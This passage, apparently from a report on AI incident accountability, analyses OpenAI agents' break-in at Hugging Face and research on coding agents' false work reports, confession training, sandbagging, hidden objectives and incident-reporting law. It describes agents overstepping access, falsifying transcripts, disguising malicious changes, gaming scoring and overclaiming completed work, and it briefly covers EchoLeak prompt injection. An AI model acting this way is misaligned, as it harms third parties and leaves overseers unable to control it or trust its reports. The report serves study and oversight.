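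OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the draft. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and cut some details of the main model's training. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes to both. They state that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers can't check this.

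Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to be tactful that a regulator with legal powers does not have.

### How the investigators found that most of the transcripts were missing

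OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked. Each transcript records one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much the search had missed.

They had a way to find out, because OpenAI had also given them a copy of the message board on which the agents had written to each other. On their second visit they drew 100 messages from it at random and tried to find each one in the transcript of the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three:

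3 / 15 = 20%

With so few messages, the true share could have been between about 7 and 45 per cent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time it selected the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. When the investigators sampled another 100 messages, they could match 99 to an agent in their collection.

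On the third visit, the investigators discovered from the extra transcripts that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published without knowing this.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the other transcripts. It had offered the second visit partly to answer questions about how it chose the first set, and it checked the investigators' estimate with a larger sample of its own. But a less helpful company could have ended the investigation after the first visit. The test also worked only because the investigators had two records of the same events and could use one to look for gaps in the other. In the soap factory, a supervisor with a few pages of the machine's log would need something similar, such as numbered entries, to know whether anyone had left pages out.

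The message board may not have been complete. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by then agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so they could have altered or deleted messages. The investigators think this unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they didn't have the transcripts from the last few days.

### The analyst that took part in the attack

Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of this OpenAI model had taken part in the attack.

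One of these analysts missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators were more worried by the analysts' tendency to see events as the attacking agents had than by these mistakes. In one case, an attacking agent had used a stolen password to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, and had disguised the change with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that summarised this episode did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to look again, suggested that the first had made the episode sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

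The staff of Bomber Command's Wellington group sided with their own crews in much the same way, although those officers were not copies of the pilots. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They read many messages and selected passages themselves, but several of their most quoted numbers depend on the model's judgement.

### Where the two August reports agree and differ

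Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document comments on the other. A reader has to compare them.

| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models involved | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% and 5% of the agents | Confirmed |
| First commands run on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 | Confirmed |
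| Number of agents | No total | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack | Added |
| Main motive | To find solutions to the test | To learn how the test was scored | Corrected |
| Falsified records | No effect on the logs its graders and monitors see | At least 96 transcripts affected | In conflict |
| Attempts to deceive people | Little evidence | Rare and weak | Confirmed |
| Missed warnings | Several | Outside the agreement | Unchecked |
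| Effects of training | Made the behaviour worse | Outside the agreement | Unchecked |

The reports' agreement on timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use OpenAI's records. The investigators also had to estimate the times of individual actions, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Hugging Face's logs are better confirmation. In the daily totals that noze gives, 7,677 of the attacker's actions, or 44 per cent, took place on 11 July, the same day that traffic on the agents' message board peaked.

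On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login tokens that someone had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI counts 14 of them and the investigators count two that worked, a small difference that remains unexplained.

#### How many agents took part

skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post on a link blog, quotes Hugging Face's description of the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent". That was a natural reading of the victim's logs. OpenAI describes a "collective", but mostly recounts the attack through individual agents and does not add them up. The outside report is therefore the only one to give readers a sense of scale.

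The figure of 700 is approximate. It comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts and includes agents that only helped to prepare the attack, for instance by searching the internet for Hugging Face passwords. The share of agents that joined may be more revealing than the total. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, which would be hard to blame on a few faulty agents.

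OpenAI's own figures help explain why the agents were there. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers think that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's figure, since at least one model had solved each of the other 78 per cent. One explanation is that models had solved some of the impossible tasks by a forbidden route. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the agent had the right string, not how it got it.

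#### What the agents were after

OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The investigators think that most went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer for any task. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They wanted the clues so that they could fool this check. The check did not exist, so they could have just submitted their answers.

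To test this explanation, the investigators had their AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found an interest in the scoring in 97 of the agents, and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. They judged scoring to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Stronger evidence for the explanation is that the agents already had the answers before the attack began.

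Hugging Face had also been cautious about motive. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that an edit to one of the published accounts replaced a firm statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections to the test.

The difference affects the remedy. A company can lock the answers away if agents are stealing them, but that won't help if the agents are trying to deceive an examiner. The company then also has to worry about whether it can trust its other tests. OpenAI says elsewhere in its report that agents tried to trick the scoring, but it treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

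Early press coverage was kinder to the agents. Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not even have thought of what they were doing as cheating. The transcripts don't support this. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. None of them alerted a human. (How far anyone should trust an AI system's written reasoning is a separate question.)

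#### Did the agents falsify the records?

The two reports seem to contradict each other most directly about the agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their collection, in which the recorded result of a command was false. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues believe their transcripts were the kind of record a grader would have used.

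Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read some other log, but OpenAI doesn't say so. The falsified results the investigators found were all obvious, small-scale tests, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting an earlier part of its transcript. They admit that a skilful forgery would have been harder to find. The risk of undetected forgery matters for any incident report that uses transcripts as its independent record.

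### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report is the main account of how the company failed to contain its agents and why it took so long to notice, because no outsider examined either question. The report is fairly candid, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used it to argue that the company had missed several chances to prevent the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
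|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test were probing the internal network and exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal system that supplied them with software | Took the system offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
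| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had suffered an attack by an unknown AI system | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI asked Hugging Face, the victim, about an attack by OpenAI's own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the question to 16 July instead of 17 July.

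The entry for 27 June shows that the people who responded that day knew agents were using the software system as a message board. Yet according to OpenAI's report, when the company rebuilt that system on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests, just as United's warning about Dulles never reached TWA.

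These admissions embarrass OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to invent them, so they are easier to believe than the report's claims that flatter the company. OpenAI says that its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that agents became over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they had the instructions and software that its customers use. Both claims may be correct, but they come from the company's own experiments, some of which it calls preliminary, and the investigators had agreed not to assess its safeguards.

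Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its explanation of how the model came to behave this way, either. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later reviewed the training records and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended, and that such behaviour had increased. These findings are useful and go well beyond the outside report, which could not cover training, but they would be more credible if someone outside OpenAI had read the same records.

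OpenAI's description of this model also changed. In July it called the model a pre-release system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August it said the model had never been intended for release. The investigators repeat the later description and attribute it to OpenAI. They did not examine whether the model might have influenced products indirectly, for example by producing training data for other models. Dubach defends such revisions if companies date and explain them, because readers can then see what the company knew at each stage.

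### Findings without a grade

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators graded the incident. Together their reports contain most of what a paired report needs, including a long account by the company responsible and an assessment by people who didn't work for it. But the investigators assessed the agents, not the company's account. Readers who want to know how accurate OpenAI's report is must compare two long documents and notice, for example, that they disagree about falsified records. If the investigators had read OpenAI's report a week before publication, they could have pointed out the disagreement, and OpenAI could have answered.

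Severity would have been harder to grade. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. Judged by actual harm, the breach was modest. But the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. One of them noticed that it could restart or delete the company's machines, and decided that doing so would be unethical. A grader using the European aviation method would have to decide whether an agent's restraint counts as a remaining barrier.

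A grade for OpenAI's conduct would depend on what its staff knew at each point. The decision of 27 June looks terrible now, but most of its critics know about the attack on Hugging Face, which makes outcome bias hard to avoid. On 7 July the staff had more reason for caution, because they had just found that agents had taken over an internal system. In their defence, they had closed the route the agents had used, and the agents then found another that nobody knew about. An outsider could have weighed these points if the agreement had allowed it.

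With no official grade, others judged OpenAI's conduct themselves. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under American computer crime law, and wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After it found out, its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, The Record reported. Both judgements could be right, since a company can be reckless without meaning harm, but nobody had examined OpenAI's conduct closely enough to establish whether they were.

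The investigators may have been wise not to grade the company. They were at OpenAI's offices by invitation, and a public grade of "poor" could have discouraged OpenAI and others from inviting them in the future. OpenAI let them return twice for more evidence and allowed their findings to be published, even though the findings were damaging. That is some reason to think that a company will tolerate outside findings, but it doesn't show that one would tolerate a grade.

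Grades would be more useful for choosing among incidents than for summing up this one. METR has documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour by agents at the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to keep a log of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Somebody would first have to decide which were most serious, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts do with event reports from nuclear plants.

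OpenAI is developing a severity scale that would cover attempts to escape a test environment and unauthorised cooperation between agents. Each level would require a response from OpenAI's staff, such as alerting senior people. Such a rule might have stopped the test on 27 June, when whoever was on call had to decide whether to stop it. But OpenAI's own employees would assign the level, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone outside the company would see the rating.

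## AI systems that write accounts of their own conduct

AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but people wrote the reports about it. AI systems can also write their own accounts, as coding agents do every day. A developer gives an agent a job, works on something else, and later reads the agent's summary of what it did. Few developers check each step, so the summary may be the only account that anyone reads.

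### How accurate agents' work reports are

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 work reports by coding agents from real projects against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 per cent).

They also studied 339 faulty claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated success. One agent announced that it had fixed a fault in setting up a database. It checked its new code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code threw away every instruction it was supposed to run.

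Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents' accounts of their work without anyone having to judge its quality. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files and state what the review had covered. They then used ordinary software to determine which files each agent had read. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if a single distinctive line from it reached the agent. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 reviews.

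| What the agent reported | Incomplete reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Every model gave misleading reports on more than half of its incomplete reviews, but not always in the same way. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed that the review was complete in 10 per cent of these cases and did not mention the gap in another 66 per cent. A grader who checked only for false statements would have given its reports high marks.

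Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven across 5,851 coding sessions. A summary should leave out most of the detail, but reports on sessions that later needed human correction covered about as much as the others. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the level of detail that something had gone wrong.

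### False accounts and mistaken accounts

An account is false if its writer had the truth available and wrote something else, and mistaken if the writer didn't know better. In the soap factory, the operator who pressed the wrong button wrote a mistaken account, and the one who didn't mention the taped-down guard switch wrote a false one. An organisation can discourage false accounts by changing what people gain from writing them, but it can prevent mistaken ones only by giving the writers better information.

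The distinction is harder to apply to an AI model because there is no reliable way to establish what the model believed, so researchers use substitutes. Smyth and colleagues check only whether a report contradicts the agent's own transcript, which the agent had available when it wrote the report. Yang and colleagues separate claims that the records contradict from claims that they fail to support, such as when an agent says a repair works but never tested it. Neither method proves an intention to deceive, since an agent could have lost track of a long transcript.

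### How OpenAI's confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to report its own misconduct. The model first answers a user's request, then receives a separate instruction to write a confession. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed each, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A second model, the judge, grades the confession for completeness and accuracy.

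This is close to a paired report with an accuracy grade, although both the author and the grader are AI models. OpenAI uses the grade to train the author. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the kinds that score well.

OpenAI's method gives the answer and the confession separate scores, and neither score affects the other. If admitting to a shortcut lowered the answer's score, the model would learn to stop admitting it. A model that cheats on a test and says so keeps the points it got by cheating and can also earn full marks for the confession.

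Pilots get less generous protection, because the Federal Aviation Administration may waive a pilot's fine but can still find that the pilot broke the rules. OpenAI's method also avoids a problem in Levitt and Snyder's model, in which paying employees for bad news rewards those who slacked. An accurate report of success can earn as much as an accurate report of failure, so the AI gains nothing by failing first. However, OpenAI acknowledges that confessing does nothing to discourage misconduct.

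#### Why a model might confess truthfully

A model that has learned to fool the judge of its answers could presumably learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. They imagine a programming task so hard that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving it properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests. It will score best by cheating. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that cheated can simply show how it did so, and the judge has only one thing to check. If the judge accepts that evidence 90 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the average scores are:

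truthful confession: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

false denial: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Honesty is the better strategy for the model as long as the judge is more likely to accept the truth than a lie. That might not be true if the misconduct is subtle and hard to demonstrate, or if the model is much better at lying than the judge is at detecting lies.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge graded them, and eventually reported nearly all of the model's failures. This is encouraging, but a wrong word count is easy to admit, and easy to check once somebody has pointed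 it out.

#### How much misconduct went unreported

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, rather than of cases of misconduct alone.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, breaks down the results of five tests of whether a model hallucinates, or makes up facts.

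| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3 per cent, and the summary doesn't explain the rest. The share of hallucinations that the model failed to report was:

2.9 / (39.2 + 2.9) ≈ 7%

The share of confessions that admitted to a hallucination that never happened was higher:

11.0 / (39.2 + 11.0) ≈ 22%

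False admissions would waste an investigator's time. They may come from honest confusion, as OpenAI thinks most errors do. But a judge that readily accepts admissions could also teach a model to apologise just to be safe, as an operator might to a supervisor who expects carelessness.

In 11 of the 12 tests the summary covers, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. In the remaining test, it usually did not confess.

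#### What the confessions miss

Most of the unreported failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't recognise its mistake. Training a model to be honest won't lead it to report an error it hasn't detected.

Confessions can also state what the model did without explaining why. Barak and colleagues found that the model was generally more likely after training to state plainly that its misconduct had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures to confess on this test, the trained model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit.

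The fixed format is another limitation. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer every question on the form truthfully and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Each confession also covers only the model's last answer, but an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face may act for days.

### Asking models that have not learned to confess

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on these tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the wrong computer. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

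Some models described the action accurately and said that the rules allowed it. AISI thinks this could be a genuine misunderstanding. In that case, the account deserves a good accuracy grade, even though the model misjudged whether its conduct was allowed. A form could limit the model to reporting what it did and leave someone else to decide whether that broke the rules.

Direct questions sometimes lead a model to disclose its misconduct. In one experiment, Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined a piece of AI research and let it appear successful. The model disclosed this only when someone asked it directly to vouch for the work. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it.

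Training can make such questions much more effective. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with an objective that they told it to keep secret. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

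The original model always denied having a secret objective. These accounts were false, because the objective was in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Their training raised it from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

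That is a large effect for such simple training, but the training has two limits as a way to obtain incident reports. The trained model pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as before. It also admitted to having an objective whether or not it had achieved that objective, so its answers revealed what someone had told it to do more than what it had done. It might be harder to get a model to admit to a harmful tendency it picked up in training, because no written instruction would describe that tendency.

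### Whether a model can explain its own behaviour

An incident report should also explain why the author acted as they did. Researchers often test a model's explanations by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 93 per cent of the time, but never in its final answers. Two other models showed similar gaps. These were the most extreme cases, but they show how much someone who saw only the final answers could miss.

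The written reasoning is also incomplete. AISI found that models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the step that AISI classed as cheating.

Some researchers think hint tests can mislead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint didn't influence the reasoning. If so, a simple search for mentions can label faithful reasoning unfaithful, or unfaithful reasoning faithful. The experiments used fairly small models, so the argument is less certain to apply to the largest ones.

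Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider doesn't. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models records of their past behaviour raised it to 0.19, but a separate model that read the same records reached 0.28.

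The models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were also about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for capable AI agents in general.

Predicting future behaviour is different from describing a task that has just ended. A model writing a confession has the whole conversation in front of it. Barak and colleagues suggest that it can also draw on internal processing it never wrote down, but they have not yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate. Until someone does, Blandfort and Pawar's results are a reason to trust the written record more than the model's insight into itself.

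### Records that can check a model's account

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out three groups of evidence that an investigator needs to find out why an agent failed. The last column here adds an invented claim that each group could help to check.

| Record | What it includes | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, reasoning, actions, outputs, times | "I read every file." |
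| System documentation and access | Model version, recent changes, a way to run the model again | "I would not normally do this." |
| Tool information | The agent's tools and permissions, and any errors | "The website rejected my request." |

A log can contain an agent's own account as well as independent records. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record that a system generates in use, including the model's reasoning. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it ran a test and repeats this in its report, the reasoning doesn't independently confirm the report, because the agent wrote both. The test program's output is better evidence, as long as the agent couldn't alter it. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts, so a company should store its logs where agents can't edit them.

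Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for logs with EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Instructions hidden in an email could make Copilot reveal private information. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public descriptions aren't enough to tell which happened, and an investigator would need the email, the model's reasoning and its output.

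Logs often contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to put redacted logs in the incident report and keep the full version for investigators. Deciding how long to keep the full version is difficult. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

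Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, extend the list to attacks on agents. They would also record what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, which tasks it delegates, and what it communicates to other agents. An attacker could plant something in an agent's memory long before it has any effect, so even logs kept for six months might expire too soon. The records may also be hard to combine because computers' clocks differ. Collecting the records in one reporting system also gives attackers a new target.

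Delegation can also make an AI system's account of its work misleading. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents it delegates work to without verifying them. The user then receives a report that reads as first-hand, though it includes another agent's unverified claims.

### Reports that look right

Companies can also ask a language model to write up an incident it took no part in. Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, a blog post about software failures, objects that such a report will have the right form and sound plausible even when it is wrong. The model may invent connections between systems or miss real ones, and it won't interview the people involved. A person who writes the report has to work out whether the explanation fits the evidence, and will probably notice more errors than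 someone who only skims a finished draft.

According to the post, models can save a great deal of tedious work in gathering the data, but its strongest point is that there is no obvious way to test for a bad report. A wrong explanation of an outage can go unnoticed for years, whereas bad code eventually fails, as the database repair did.

Claims about what an agent did are easier to test, because an evaluator can compare them with the log. Yang and colleagues built a tool on GPT-6 Astra that makes this comparison, looking for the kinds of faulty claim they had already catalogued. It scored about 93 per cent on a version of F1 that averages over faithful and unfaithful verdicts. The same model scored about 80 per cent when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both versions could read the records, so the catalogue and the more structured procedure seem to explain the higher score.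 Both scores measure agreement with labels from two of the researchers, who could have made mistakes.

### Model graders and their relatives

A model that grades reports may respond to how they sound. Yang and colleagues cite research in which model judges relied on surface signs of success, such as confident closing language. They also describe a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised the judge's scores without making the output more accurate.

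A grader from the same model family as the author adds another risk, because two copies of one model had the same training and may make the same mistakes even when they have all the evidence. Bomber Command's officers, by contrast, shared their crews' mistakes because they had no other evidence. Shared training may be why the GPT-5.6 Sol analysts in the Hugging Face investigation played down what other copies of the model had done, although one example can't establish the cause.

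Smyth and colleagues limited this risk by giving their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, less to decide. It graded reports by several other Claude models, but ordinary software had already established which files each agent had touched, so the judge couldn't credit an agent with reading a file it hadn't opened. The judge only had to decide what each agent had claimed about the files, though it could still misread a report.

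The same set-up could measure how much it matters whether the judge and the agent come from the same model family. Researchers could give the judges the raw transcripts instead of the list of files, and have models from several companies grade the same reports. If Claude judges missed more false claims by Claude agents than other judges did, and GPT judges did the same for GPT agents, a company would have good reason to buy its grader from a competitor.

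## Legal duties to report AI failures

A company that checks its agents' reports can usually keep the results to itself. OpenAI chose to publish its account of the attack on Hugging Face. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report some failures to the authorities, but these laws cover few events, and a company can comply with California's or New York's law by writing a few sentences.

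### What companies must report and when

California's law, SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

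- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), steals them or changes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

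A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. New York Governor Kathy Hochul had also wanted to copy California's deadline, which gives a company 15 days and applies only once an incident has definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders won a 72-hour deadline instead. The 72 hours begin once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

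The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares this rule with American rules and with voluntary frameworks proposed by other bodies.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights |
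| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Dates, the system, what went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause in a final report |
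| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Postponed |

In both states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Under EU law, high-risk AI systems include software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

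The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI builds. A company can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that it follows these rules. The European Commission has published a separate incident form for the most powerful of these models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Sidhu and colleagues draw on the Code when they recommend that companies record a model's inputs, outputs and version number, and keep any user complaints or news stories that help explain an incident.

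### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it may not have covered the attack. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out three of the law's four kinds of incident. Even a complete loss of control, the third kind, doesn't count if it hurts nobody. American nuclear companies, by contrast, must report any condition that could have stopped a reactor from shutting down.

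The remaining ground for reporting is deception, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine its conditions one at a time in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis published by the Institute for Law and AI. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but note that public accounts did not say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They mainly doubt whether the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it did little financial damage and was a long way from killing 50 people.

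The evidence of deception has become stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents had planned to fool the scoring and had falsified transcripts. The law refers to a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring. This could well include a failed attempt, so the law might apply even if OpenAI replied that neither the plans nor the falsified transcripts affected its actual monitoring.

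Whether the incident posed a catastrophic risk is also a closer question than it first appears. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped the developer's control, and California's definition lists both as types of behaviour that can create such a risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a modest break-in shows that a far more destructive one has become more likely, and the company has to make the first judgement.

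This means the company has to grade the incident before it writes its account. It could avoid reporting by grading the incident too low, much as a hospital trust avoided telling its regulator about a nearly fatal incident by classing it as "low harm". A company also has to explain in its report why the incident qualifies, so it cannot send a doubtful case to the state for a decision without arguing that its own model created a catastrophic risk.

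Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, unless OpenAI or the state announces it, because the reports are confidential.

If the attack did qualify, OpenAI met the spirit of either state's deadline by telling the public on 21 July, the day after it linked the unusual activity in its systems to Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force.

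New York's "reasonable belief" rule could have mattered more earlier, when OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its internal systems. If that takeover had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. It is doubtful that the takeover would have counted, for the same reasons as with the later attack, but a report then would have been far more useful than one in August.

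The EU's general definition of a serious incident does not clearly fit the attack either. The agents did not disable Hugging Face's machines, and a lawyer would have to argue that the break-in counted as serious harm to property. A company that has signed the Code of Practice may have promised to report more than this definition covers.

### Loopholes in reporting rules

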